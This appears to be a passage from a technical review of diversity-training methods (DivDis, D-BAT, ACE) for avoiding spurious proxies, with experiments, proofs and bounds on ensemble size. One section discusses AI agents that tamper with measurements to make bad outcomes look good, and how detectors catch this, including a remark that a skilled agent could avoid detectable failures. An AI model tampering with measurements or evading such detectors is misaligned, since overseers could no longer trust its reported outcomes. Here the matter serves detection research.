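Benoit and colleagues used an *agreement score* to test whether real networks have such a preference. To compute it, they label a dataset with a hypothesis, train two networks on those labels from different random starting points, and measure how often their predictions agree on new inputs. If the networks mostly agree, the hypothesis suits the learner's inductive bias. Networks trained on arbitrary labels agree much less often.

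Their first task used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The intended hypothesis separated five of the classes from the other five. The proxy was a labelling that an earlier study had found especially easy for networks to learn. The two labellings matched on all the training images and were unrelated on the unlabelled pool. They then trained DivDis and D-BAT on this task, relabelled the data with the resulting heads and measured the scores. They did the same for Waterbirds. None of the networks in the table was pretrained.

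| Hypothesis | Agreement score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement score, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on target inputs | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The heads were about as easy to learn as the intended hypothesis, so they were not arbitrary labelings like those in the theorem. But they were only slightly more accurate than chance on CIFAR-10, and far less accurate than chance in the hardest Waterbirds group. Two other architectures showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with agreement scores between 0.85 and 0.90 and accuracies between 56% and 60%.

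The agreement score is a lenient test because a network produced the labels, and a second network of the same kind can probably imitate them more easily than it can learn human labels. This may be why several heads scored higher than the intended hypothesis. But the accuracies don't depend on this measure, and they show that a head can suit the learner's bias well and still be wrong.

With ImageNet pretraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, while both agreement scores fell slightly to 0.86. The networks had a strong bias with or without pretraining, but it favoured classifying by the bird only in the pretrained ones.

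### The best and second-best network

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, with two heads each, on the perfectly correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects. For Office-Home, the networks learned from product photographs and clip art, and the target images were ordinary photographs.

The table shows six of the ten combinations. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. "Supervised" means pretraining with ImageNet labels, while MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways to pretrain on the same images without labels. The D-BAT figures are for the second model, and the DivDis figures are for the better head.

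| Network | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
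| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

On Waterbirds, replacing the best network with the second best lowers worst-group accuracy by 10.5 points for D-BAT and 21.1 points for DivDis. On Office-Home, the same replacement lowers accuracy by 17.3 points for D-BAT and 14.8 points for DivDis. The best network also differs between the datasets. The supervised transformer is best on Office-Home with both methods, but with DivDis on Waterbirds it is 48 points behind the supervised ResNet.

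The results support diversity training more strongly on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Waterbirds, D-BAT and DivDis each give the supervised ResNet more than double the accuracy it gets from ordinary training. On Office-Home, D-BAT raises the supervised transformer's accuracy by 3.3 points, while DivDis lowers it by 5.2. With ordinary training, the same transformer beats every other network in the comparison, whether or not those networks use a diversity loss.

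ImageNet accuracy does not tell developers in advance which pretrained network will avoid the problem. The MAE transformer has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained networks after fine-tuning, but it is far from the best on either dataset. The DINO transformer ranks third on ImageNet and fails with DivDis on both. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. Models that do better on familiar data often do better on new data too, but the paper shows that this pattern can arise merely from averaging over very different kinds of new inputs. The pattern therefore may not support many researchers' conclusion that harmful proxies are rare.

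### More heads

Benoit and colleagues tested whether coverage depends only on the number of heads. If it does, extra heads should make up for a second-best network, so they took the second-best network for each method and dataset and trained up to five heads.

| Method and dataset | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads | Best network, 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
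| DivDis, Waterbirds | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

D-BAT keeps its earlier models when it trains a new one, so its best score cannot fall. On Waterbirds, its third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, well below the second. DivDis retrains all its heads together, and its best head can get worse.

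On Waterbirds, the best DivDis head became less accurate as the ensemble grew to 64 heads. This is weaker evidence about coverage because the optimization itself seems to fail. Benoit and colleagues suspect that, beyond about eight heads, the failure comes from averaging the diversity loss over all pairs. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads barely affect the average. The researchers suggest that penalizing the worst pair might work better. They did not test D-BAT at this size because of the compute required.

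Rubinstein and colleagues met a similar problem when they applied both losses to ImageNet with five heads, training only the last two layers of a pretrained network. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five heads gave an average of only 1.04 different labels per image with either loss, compared with 1.09 for networks trained independently. On ImageNet-A, a separate test set, averaging the heads gave 36.3% accuracy with the DivDis loss and 37.8% with the D-BAT loss, while a single model reached 37.9%. Adding a diversity loss therefore doesn't guarantee a diverse ensemble. Because these ensembles were hardly diverse, the results don't show what a diverse ensemble of that size would cover.

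Benoit and colleagues recommend giving heads different architectures and pretraining. Their comparison suggests this could help, because an ensemble that pooled the heads from all ten networks would contain both the best head for Waterbirds and the best head for Office-Home, and no single network provided both. It would still cover only the hypotheses that at least one of the ten networks tends to learn.

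### The right network depends on the unlabelled pool

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues reversed which architecture did better by changing only the unlabelled pool. They returned to the CIFAR-10 task with two proxy labelings, each easier for one architecture to learn than the intended labeling. The first was easier for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple fully connected network, and the second for a ResNet-18. The training set contained about 12,000 images on which both proxies matched the intended label.

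In the first pool of about 24,000 images, the MLP's proxy was always wrong and the ResNet's proxy was right half the time. In the second pool, the ResNet's proxy was always wrong and the MLP's was right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of D-BAT with two models on new images from the same distribution as the pool.

| Unlabelled pool | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's proxy always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
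| ResNet's proxy always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The first D-BAT model learns the proxy its architecture is biased toward. The second model reverses the first's answers, as in the two-feature case. This gives the intended labels if the proxy is always wrong on the pool, but not if it is right half the time, so the result depends on the share of conflict cases as well as on the architecture. A vision transformer and a ResNet-18 showed the same reversal, though less sharply.

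Benoit and colleagues built these pools deliberately, knowing both proxies, and compare the procedure to an adversarial attack. They ran it only with D-BAT. The experiment shows how large the effect can be, but not how often developers would encounter it. However, developers who don't know the proxy can't check which of the two pools theirs resembles.

### The reply that networks do not choose among all labelings

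An obvious reply to the theorem is that no real network would learn a Hadamard code. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more generally that neural networks can express an enormous range of functions but tend towards those of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those that a short computer program can produce. Real-world data also tend to have low complexity, so one kind of model can do well on many different problems.

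On this argument, the class contains every labeling, but training is more likely to return some diverse ensembles than others. Predicting failure from the theorem requires the extra premise that all of them are equally likely. Benoit and colleagues also reject that premise. They point out that two heads were usually enough in the original DivDis and D-BAT experiments, although the pools contained far more than two inputs, so the heads must have been biased towards hypotheses that generalize. The theorem shows that success depends on this bias, because the diversity loss doesn't itself favor hypotheses that generalize.

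The experiments give little reason to rely on a bias without testing it. On CIFAR-10, the heads had high agreement scores but at most 60% accuracy. The simplicity argument is also too weak to establish coverage. Its bound limits a model's expected error to its training error plus a term that is small for compressible models. This applies to new inputs from the training distribution, where the background classifier is as accurate as the animal classifier. If both are simple, the bound does not favour the animal classifier over the background classifier.

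*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines what could justify a preference for simple hypotheses. For instance, the world itself may be simple, or the way people collect and classify data may produce simple datasets. Neither possibility helps to separate the intended feature from a proxy. For example, if photographers find their cows in meadows, a rule about grass fits their dataset and is as simple as the rule about cows.

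A stronger reply denies the theorem's own premise by making the class smaller, as linear classifiers do, and limits on capacity can reduce the necessary number of heads enormously. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee for rules that use only k of n features. Under its theorem, a rule that fits the training data best will also do well on the target distribution if the number of training examples is at least

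C (VC + k log n + log(1/δ)) / (r²ε²).

C is a constant, VC measures how many labelings the underlying rules can produce, δ is the permitted probability of failure and ε is an error tolerance. r reflects how well the training distribution covers the target distribution on the features that matter. Adding irrelevant features only slightly increases the number of examples needed, because n appears only inside a logarithm. But comparing the animal rule with the background rule depends on cases where the two conflict. If these never occur in training, r is zero and no number of examples is enough.

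## Selective disagreement and the share of conflict cases

In the experiment with two architectures, changing the unlabelled pool was enough to reverse which one did better. The mix rate, or share of conflict cases, also affects whether an ensemble contains the intended hypothesis. For two features A and B, it is

r = P( A(x) ≠ B(x) ).

Lee and colleagues use the similar term "mix ratio" for something else, namely how closely the training data resemble the target data.

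Benoit and colleagues studied the effect of the mix rate in the linear task where the training points fill two quadrants of a square. They assumed that the first head had learned the proxy and calculated which second head the diversity loss would produce. At a mix rate of 1, the second D-BAT head is the intended classifier. The second DivDis head, in a version that trains heads one after another, is the diagonal classifier, which weights the intended feature and the proxy equally. At a mix rate of 0.5, the second DivDis head is the intended classifier, and the second D-BAT head is the exact opposite of the proxy. This D-BAT head would mislabel every training point, so the result shows how the disagreement penalty pushes a head, not which predictor consistent with the training data D-BAT would find.

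The same pattern appeared in images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. Adding heads or changing the weight on the diversity loss did not make up for the drop. Benoit and colleagues concluded that new methods should adapt to the pool.

### How ACE chooses where heads disagree

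ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, takes an assumed minimum mix rate as a setting. Its heads must disagree confidently on that share of the pool and may agree on the rest.

1. Choose a lower bound for each pattern of disagreement. Pattern (1,0) means that the first head outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, and pattern (0,1) is the reverse.
2. For every unlabelled input in a batch, multiply the probability that the first head gives to label 1 by the probability that the second gives to label 0. The product is the probability of pattern (1,0).
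3. Keep the inputs with the highest products. The number to keep is the lower bound times the batch size, rounded down.
4. On these inputs, train the first head towards 1 and the second towards 0, with the penalty −log p₁(1) − log p₂(0).
5. Do the same for pattern (0,1), and add both penalties to the classification loss on the labelled source data.

The image experiments used batches of 64 unlabelled inputs. A total bound of 0.1, split evenly between the patterns, selects three inputs per pattern, and a total bound of 0.5 selects 16 per pattern. Only selected inputs add to the penalty. Suppose the first head gives "cow" a probability of 0.6 on a photograph and the second gives it 0.3. The probability of pattern (1,0) is then 0.42. If this is among the highest in the batch, the photograph is selected and adds a penalty of 0.87, which falls to 0.10 once the heads reach 0.95 and 0.05.

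This is a form of *self-training*, in which a model's own predictions serve as labels, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. In the experiments, the bound starts at zero and rises in equal steps each epoch (one pass through the training data), so the heads first learn from the inputs on which they already differ most.

An aggregated variant sets one bound for disagreement of either kind. All the selected inputs may then show the same pattern.

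The company Aligned AI partly funded the work and has a commercial interest in the method. Fortune (2023) described Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, as the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, and reported that a patent for ACE was pending. ACE then stood for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" and referred to an agent. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied that agent to a standard test of goal misgeneralization, a video game in which an agent can learn to head for the lower right instead of getting the coin. They reported success without any new reward information. According to Fortune, the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places.

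### Three propositions about the true pair

If a loss is proper, training can never improve its score by moving away from the right answer, which for two features is the pair of pure heads, A and B. Daniels and colleagues prove one proposition for each of the three diversity losses:

- The DivDis loss is proper only at the mix rate a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, where a and b are the shares of target inputs on which A and B equal 1. If both shares are one half, this mix rate is 0.5.
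- The D-BAT loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1.
- The ACE loss is proper whenever no assumed bound exceeds the true share of its pattern.

The proof for DivDis uses only the mutual information term, whose minimum is zero. The true pair reaches zero only if A and B are independent. If they are, the share of inputs with A = 1 and B = 0 is a(1 − b) and the share with A = 0 and B = 1 is (1 − a)b, which add up to the stated mix rate. Conversely, the mix rate is a + b − 2s, where s is the share of inputs on which both features are 1. This equals the stated rate only when s = ab, which for two binary features means they are independent.

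The D-BAT penalty is zero only if the heads are certain to disagree on every pool input, and the true pair does this only when every input is a conflict case.

For ACE, suppose the bound for pattern (1,0) is 5% and at least 5% of the pool shows cows on sand. The true pair assigns this pattern a probability of 1 on those photographs and 0 elsewhere, so the selection contains only cows on sand and the penalty is zero. If less than 5% of the pool shows cows on sand, the selection must include other photographs, and the true pair is penalized on them even though it classifies them correctly.

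Unbalanced features change the best mix rate for DivDis. In one task, the inputs are photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, the label is hair colour and the proxy is gender. When Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate of this task, the true pair became independent at about 0.75.

They also stress that properness is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true pair. Ordinary training with no diversity loss is proper, because the true pair fits the source data perfectly, but every other consistent pair fits it perfectly too. ACE has the same weakness once there are more than two features. H₁ and H₂, two of the mixed heads from the three-feature example, differ in each direction on a quarter of the inputs, so their ACE loss is zero with bounds of up to 25% per pattern, although neither head is pure.

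### The mixed pair when conflict cases are common

The four consistent heads on two binary features show how much the mix rate can matter. At equal frequencies, {A, B} had lower mutual information than the mixed pair {A-and-B, A-or-B}. At a mix rate of 0.9, cows on sand and camels on grass each make up 45% of the pool, while cows on grass and camels on sand each make up 5%.

A and B still output 1 on half the inputs each, but they agree on only 10% of them. Their mutual information is

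0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.368 nats.

A-and-B outputs 1 on only 5% of the inputs, and A-or-B outputs 1 on 95%. Both output 1 on one 5% share and both output 0 on another, and on the remaining 90% A-and-B outputs 0 while A-or-B outputs 1. Their mutual information is

0.1 ln(1/0.95) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.9025) ≈ 0.003 nats.

The mutual information term therefore strongly favours the mixed pair. A and B are now nearly opposites, so the output of each is highly informative about the other's. The mixed heads are nearly constant, so their outputs share almost no information. But each mixed head is wrong on one of the two common kinds of conflict case, which gives the pair a coverage error of 45%.

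| | Mix rate 0.1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of {A, B} | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Mutual information of {A-and-B, A-or-B} | 0.427 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Mutual information of one pure and one mixed head | 0.526 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Coverage error of {A-and-B, A-or-B} | 5% | 25% | 45% |

The mixed pair overtakes the pure pair at a mix rate of about 0.64. At a mix rate of 0.1, the DivDis loss is not proper, because the true pair's mutual information is well above zero. The true pair still has the lowest loss of the six possible pairs, so an improper loss doesn't always favour the wrong heads. This example is easier than most, though, because the inputs that aren't conflict cases are identical to training inputs, and every consistent head labels them correctly. With photographs, heads could also lower the loss by disagreeing on new pictures of cows on grass.

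### Two ways to restore the pure pair

The label-share regularizer in the DivDis loss can reverse the preference for mixed heads. If the developers expect each label on half the pool, a head that outputs 1 on 5% of it incurs

0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.495 nats,

and so does a head that outputs 1 on 95%. With equal weights on the two terms, the mixed pair's total is 0.992 nats and the pure pair's is still 0.368. If each pair of heads counts once, the regularizer needs at least 0.37 times the weight of the mutual information term.

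Lee and colleagues gave the mutual information term and the regularizer equal weight in their toy task and in the digit-and-vehicle task, but on a perfectly correlated text task they weighted mutual information at 1,000 and the regularizer at 0 or 0.1. Those text-task weights would not restore the pure pair at a mix rate of 0.9.

The regularizer also has to be set to the right label shares. When every target input in the CelebA task is a conflict case, one of the two true features equals 1 on about 2% of inputs and the other on about 98%. A regularizer set to an even split would penalize each pure head by about 0.6 nats.

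The two DivDis terms also do not reward confidence. In the example with a mix rate of 0.9, both terms are exactly zero if head A is paired with a low-confidence head that gives "cow" a probability of 4/9 for a cow on sand and 5/9 for a camel on grass. The low-confidence head's preferred labels only narrowly match B, and a slight change could turn it into a mixed head.

ACE excludes the mixed pair by requiring disagreement in both directions. If each head gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9, the pure pair has a penalty of 0.21 on every selected input, in either direction. The mixed pair disagrees in one direction on 90% of the pool but never in the other, because A-and-B never outputs 1 where A-or-B outputs 0. Even the inputs closest to the missing direction have a penalty of 2.41 each. This works at any mix rate, as long as both bounds hold and are above zero.

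The aggregated variant drops this requirement. The mixed pair disagrees on 90% of the inputs, so it can meet a single overall bound as easily as the pure pair, and the two pairs have the same loss. A pair of one pure and one mixed head also meets the bound when the bound is no higher than the share of one kind of conflict case.

Daniels and colleagues used the aggregated variant on their more realistic datasets because the two kinds of conflict case can be unevenly represented. In the CelebA task, at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind makes up 49% of the target inputs and the other only 1%. Splitting a total bound of 0.1 evenly would mean assuming 5% of each, and the ACE loss would no longer be proper. In their comparison, separate bounds worked better on the balanced datasets and the aggregated variant on the unbalanced ones. Developers who don't know how the conflict cases divide must therefore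 choose between separate bounds, which may be false, and the aggregated loss, which allows mixed heads.

### Gaps between concepts

Daniels and colleagues also argue that confident heads tend to match human concepts. Their argument is related to the *cluster assumption* in semi-supervised learning, which is that inputs form clusters, members of a cluster share a class, and few examples lie between classes. For example, few animals are halfway between a cow and a camel. If few examples generally lie between human concepts, a classifier that places its boundary there can be confident on almost all inputs.

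We can picture the target photographs as four clusters at the corners of a square, one for each combination of animal and background. The animal classifier's boundary runs through the gap between cows and camels, and the background classifier's boundary runs through the gap between grass and sand. A classifier that weights both features equally has a diagonal boundary that cuts through the two clusters of conflict cases, so it gives many of those inputs probabilities near 0.5. If ACE selects those inputs, the penalty falls as the boundary moves out of the clusters.

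This argument counts against weighted blends, but it does not rule out every mixed head. The A-and-B head, for example, can place its boundary in the gap around the cluster of cows on grass and so be confident everywhere. Ruling it out requires that the heads disagree in both directions. A low bound also weakens the argument, because the selected inputs are the ones on which the heads already disagree most clearly, and these lie far from a diagonal boundary.

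The evidence for the argument is mostly indirect. In their toy task, Daniels and colleagues replaced the uniform square that Lee and colleagues used with four tight clusters, so they built the gaps into the data. D-BAT did poorly on datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, as their account of its first model predicts. ACE trains its heads together, so it fixes neither boundary in advance. Daniels and colleagues also cite a proof by Yining Chen and others that self-training can reduce reliance on proxies under certain conditions, but the proof assumes the classifier already favours the intended feature.

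The assumption is more plausible for some concepts than for others. Handwritten zeros and ones form separate clusters, but hair colour varies gradually, so a head may have no clear gap at which to separate blond from dark hair.

### Six datasets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the propositions on six tasks in which the proxy matched the label throughout training. Three were balanced: the four-cluster toy task, digits joined to clothes, and digits joined to vehicles. The other three were perfectly correlated versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the proxy is the presence of negation words such as "never".

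For each task, they set the mix rate of the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and trained two heads with three random seeds at each value. They compared DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training with two versions of ACE, one assuming a total bound of 0.1 and the other 0.5. They measured accuracy on the intended and proxy labels together, using test data to match heads to labels. This measure is stricter than coverage because a good score requires both heads to be right.

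| Method | Best results | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.1 | Ahead of all other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 | Accuracy falls as the mix rate rises |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | Ahead of all other methods at 0.5 and above | Poor below 0.5, where the bound is false |
| DivDis | Its own peak is at 0.5 | Falls off on both sides |
| D-BAT | Its own peak is at 1 | Falls off as the mix rate drops, with a low median throughout |

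The peaks for DivDis and D-BAT match the propositions and earlier experiments by Benoit and colleagues, who had no connection to ACE. The results for ACE itself have no such independent support.

The bound needs to be close to the true rate, as well as below it, to give good results. The bound of 0.1 held in all of these experiments, at least in total, so by the third proposition the loss stayed proper as the mix rate rose. ACE's accuracy still fell, because at a mix rate of 1, a bound of 0.1 selects only a tenth of the conflict cases and leaves the heads free to agree on the rest.

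Raising the bound gradually during training helped most when the bound was too high. It substantially improved ACE with a bound of 0.5 at low mix rates, but made only a modest difference with a bound of 0.1.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis was more accurate on the intended labels than on the proxy labels, although ordinary training favours the proxy and the loss treats the two alike. The propositions don't explain this result. Evidently, an ensemble can cover the intended feature better than the proxy for reasons unrelated to the diversity loss.

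### Estimating the bound without labels

Developers who use ACE have to choose a bound without knowing the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with many different bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data, which includes labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. As long as the bound doesn't exceed the true rate, there are enough real conflict cases for the heads to disagree on, and the loss should stay about the same. Once the bound exceeds the true rate, heads that have learned the right concepts must disagree on inputs where those concepts agree, and the loss should rise. The highest bound before the loss rises is used as the estimate of the mix rate.

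The loss signalled the mix rate very strongly on the two artificial image datasets and moderately on Waterbirds and CelebA. Daniels and colleagues knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose the cut-off for what counts as "before the rise", and they call that cut-off ad hoc. The signal also depends on the heads having learned the right concepts. If the heads can disagree on other grounds, the loss might stay low even when the bound is too high.

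The same held-out loss can help developers decide when to stop training. For ACE, it correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. Source loss alone was misleading, because lower values tended to go with worse test results. D-BAT showed the opposite, with a strong relation between source loss and test performance.

### Waterbirds with some conflict cases in training

In the original Waterbirds data, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. A head that uses only the background therefore misclassifies 5% of the training images, so it no longer fits them perfectly. The table adds ACE and ordinary training to the earlier comparison of D-BAT and DivDis on this version, with and without background labels for one head. It gives the average accuracy on each kind of label and the worst-group accuracy on birds.

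| Method | Birds | Background | Worst group | Birds, with background labels | Background, with background labels | Worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 66.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 89.7% | 54.3% |
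| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 75.6% |

If the designers intended to classify birds, ACE with a bound of 0.5 beats DivDis by only 3.2 points in the worst group when both heads learn from bird labels. That difference is well within the variation between DivDis runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did little better than ordinary training in the worst group.

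The large difference is in the other head, where ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached 90.7% on backgrounds without any background labels, nearly 18 points more than DivDis. ACE would therefore cover either intention fairly well.

High average background accuracy doesn't prove that this head is pure. In the target data for the perfectly correlated version, land birds on water make up about 40% of images and water birds on land about 10%. If the shares are the same here, a mixed head that outputs 1 for a water bird or a water background would score about 90%, because it gets the background wrong only for water birds on land. Background accuracy within each group would distinguish a pure head from this mixed one.

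### Detecting tampered measurements

The last application in the paper involves AI systems that may deceive the people who check their work. In *measurement tampering detection*, a language model learns to predict several measurements of whether an agent achieved a good outcome. The measurements are always accurate on a trusted set of examples, but on an untrusted set the agent may have tampered with them so that a bad outcome looks good. The detector has to separate real positives from fake ones.

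The intended feature is the outcome, and the proxy is whether all measurements are positive. The two match throughout the trusted set, which serves as the source data. The conflict cases are fake positives, which made up about 10% of the untrusted set, and Daniels and colleagues used ACE with a bound of 0.1.

In these benchmarks, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so only one kind of conflict case can occur and ACE needs only one pattern of disagreement. The outcome is never good when the measurements are negative, so the rule "outcome and measurements" is the same as "outcome", and "outcome or measurements" is the same as "measurements". The mixed pair that caused problems earlier therefore can't arise. It is also clear which head to select, because the outcome head predicts a bad result when the two disagree.

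Daniels and colleagues used two benchmark datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and report AUROC averaged over eight random seeds. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. The best method on both datasets was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to recognize cases where the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it scored below the probe but substantially above two simpler baselines. DivDis scored between the baselines and ACE on both datasets, and was further behind ACE on Generated Stories.

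The probe uses the measurements on the untrusted set, which ACE does not. It learns from failed attempts at tampering, in which the agent altered some measurements but not others. If an agent were skilled enough to avoid such failures, the probe would have nothing to learn from, but ACE could still work. The experiments do not test this directly. The probe also scored higher than in the original benchmark paper (0.95 and 0.86). Daniels and colleagues could not fully explain why, and they warn against comparing the two sets of figures.

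### Disagreement over unrelated features

The untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones, which gives heads another way to differ. Daniels and colleagues name this as a general limitation of their approach. Heads that perform well on the source data may still disagree because of features unrelated to the intended concept.

Suppose 10% of the pool photographs, but none of the training photographs, were taken at dusk. Half of the dusk photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. One head classifies by background. The other does too, but reverses its answer on dusk photographs. Both heads fit the training data, and they disagree on 5% of the pool in each direction. With a total bound of 0.1, they have an ACE loss of zero, the same as the true pair, though neither head classifies by animal.

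The gap argument doesn't help here if dusk photographs form their own cluster, because the second head can then be confident about all of them. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding techniques that make the network's internal representations of source and target inputs more alike, so that a difference such as the light is harder for a head to use, but they leave the combination to future work. These techniques could also remove differences that the intended concept depends on.

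## Adding predictors until none left disagrees

Two heads that disagree only about photographs taken at dusk take up both places in an ensemble of two and leave the animal classifier uncovered. If developers can keep adding heads, such disagreements only make the ensemble larger, and a simple stopping rule guarantees coverage.

1. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5%, and take any consistent predictor as the first head.
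2. Search the hypothesis class for a consistent predictor that disagrees with every current head on more than ε of the target inputs.
3. If there is one, add it and search again. If there is none, stop.

When the procedure stops, the coverage error is at most ε, whichever consistent predictor in the class the designers intended. The proof takes three lines:

- Let g be any consistent predictor in the class.
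- If g is one of the heads, the coverage error is zero.
- If g is not one of the heads, it disagrees with at least one of them on no more than ε of the target inputs, because otherwise the last search would have found something.

A set of predictors that are all more than ε apart is a *packing*, and it is *maximal* if no other predictor in the class can be added without breaking that condition. A *cover* has a member within ε of every predictor in the class. The three lines prove that a maximal packing is a cover. The proof requires no assumptions about the mix rate, the number of features or the inductive bias of a network. The intended hypothesis only has to belong to the class and fit the source data.

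High disagreement between heads doesn't give this guarantee unless the packing is maximal. In the theorem by Benoit and colleagues, every pair of heads disagrees on at least half the inputs, far more than a 5% tolerance requires. But the intended labeling also disagrees with every head on at least half the inputs, so step 2 can still find a predictor to add.

The three mixed heads H₁, H₂ and H₃ from the three-feature example also fail this test. With a tolerance of 20%, the pure head A disagrees with each of them on 25% of inputs, so the procedure continues. It ends with at most 32 of the 64 consistent predictors, because any two heads must differ on at least two of the six unseen inputs. This means no two heads can give the same answers on the first five, and there are only 32 ways to answer those. When the procedure ends, every consistent predictor differs from some head on at most one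 input, or 12.5% of inputs.

DivDis, by contrast, trains a fixed number of heads to minimize a sum over pairs. Lee and colleagues include no step to check whether there remains a consistent predictor far from all the heads.

The procedure may add more heads than necessary, but their number is bounded. If all heads are more than 2ε apart, no predictor can be within ε of two of them, so there are never more heads than predictors in the smallest ε-cover. On the quarter circle of consistent linear classifiers, with a tolerance of 5%, the procedure stops after at most ten heads, while five well-placed heads would be enough.

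### How large the ensemble can become

The number of heads depends on the flexibility of the class, which researchers usually measure by its *VC dimension*. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members can label them in every possible way. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy, 2017) defines the VC dimension as the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the plane, linear classifiers through the origin can give two points all four labelings but three points at most six of the eight, so their VC dimension is 2. In d dimensions, it is d.

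David Haussler proved a limit on packings in 1995, according to *A Note on the Size-Sensitive Packing Lemma* (2015). In a class of VC dimension d, the number of binary predictors that are all at least ε apart is at most

e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d,

where e is 2.718. The bound holds for every distribution of inputs. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bracket 2e/ε is about 54.4, its tenth power is about 2.3 × 10¹⁷, and the factor e(d + 1) is about 29.9. The result is about 7 × 10¹⁸ heads.

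| VC dimension | Haussler's bound for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 |
| 2 | about 24,000 |
| 5 | about 8 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | about 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | about 10¹⁷⁶ |

Haussler's proof is elaborate, but *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) outlines a short proof of a weaker bound. Suppose N heads are all more than ε apart.

1. Two of the heads agree on all of m random target inputs with probability less than e^(−εm). For m = 2 ln N / ε, this is 1/N².
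2. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of heads, so the chance that any pair agrees on the whole sample is below one half. Some sample of this size must therefore receive a different labeling from every head.
3. A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways, a result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma. N can't exceed this number.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this argument gives a bound of about 9 × 10²⁴, roughly a million times Haussler's. Both bounds are finite whenever the VC dimension is finite, so in that case the procedure always stops.

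Haussler's bound is too large to be practical for neural networks. With ε = 0.1, it is already 7 × 10¹⁸ heads for a VC dimension of d = 10, more than anyone could train. If a network with millions of weights had a VC dimension of only one million, the bound would have about 1.7 million digits.

However, an upper bound may be far above the number of heads that a particular problem needs. For linear classifiers in the plane, Haussler's bound is about 24,000, but on a rotationally symmetric target, at most five classifiers that fit the source data can all be more than 10% apart from each other. The bound is higher because it allows for the worst distribution of inputs and counts predictors that don't fit the source data.

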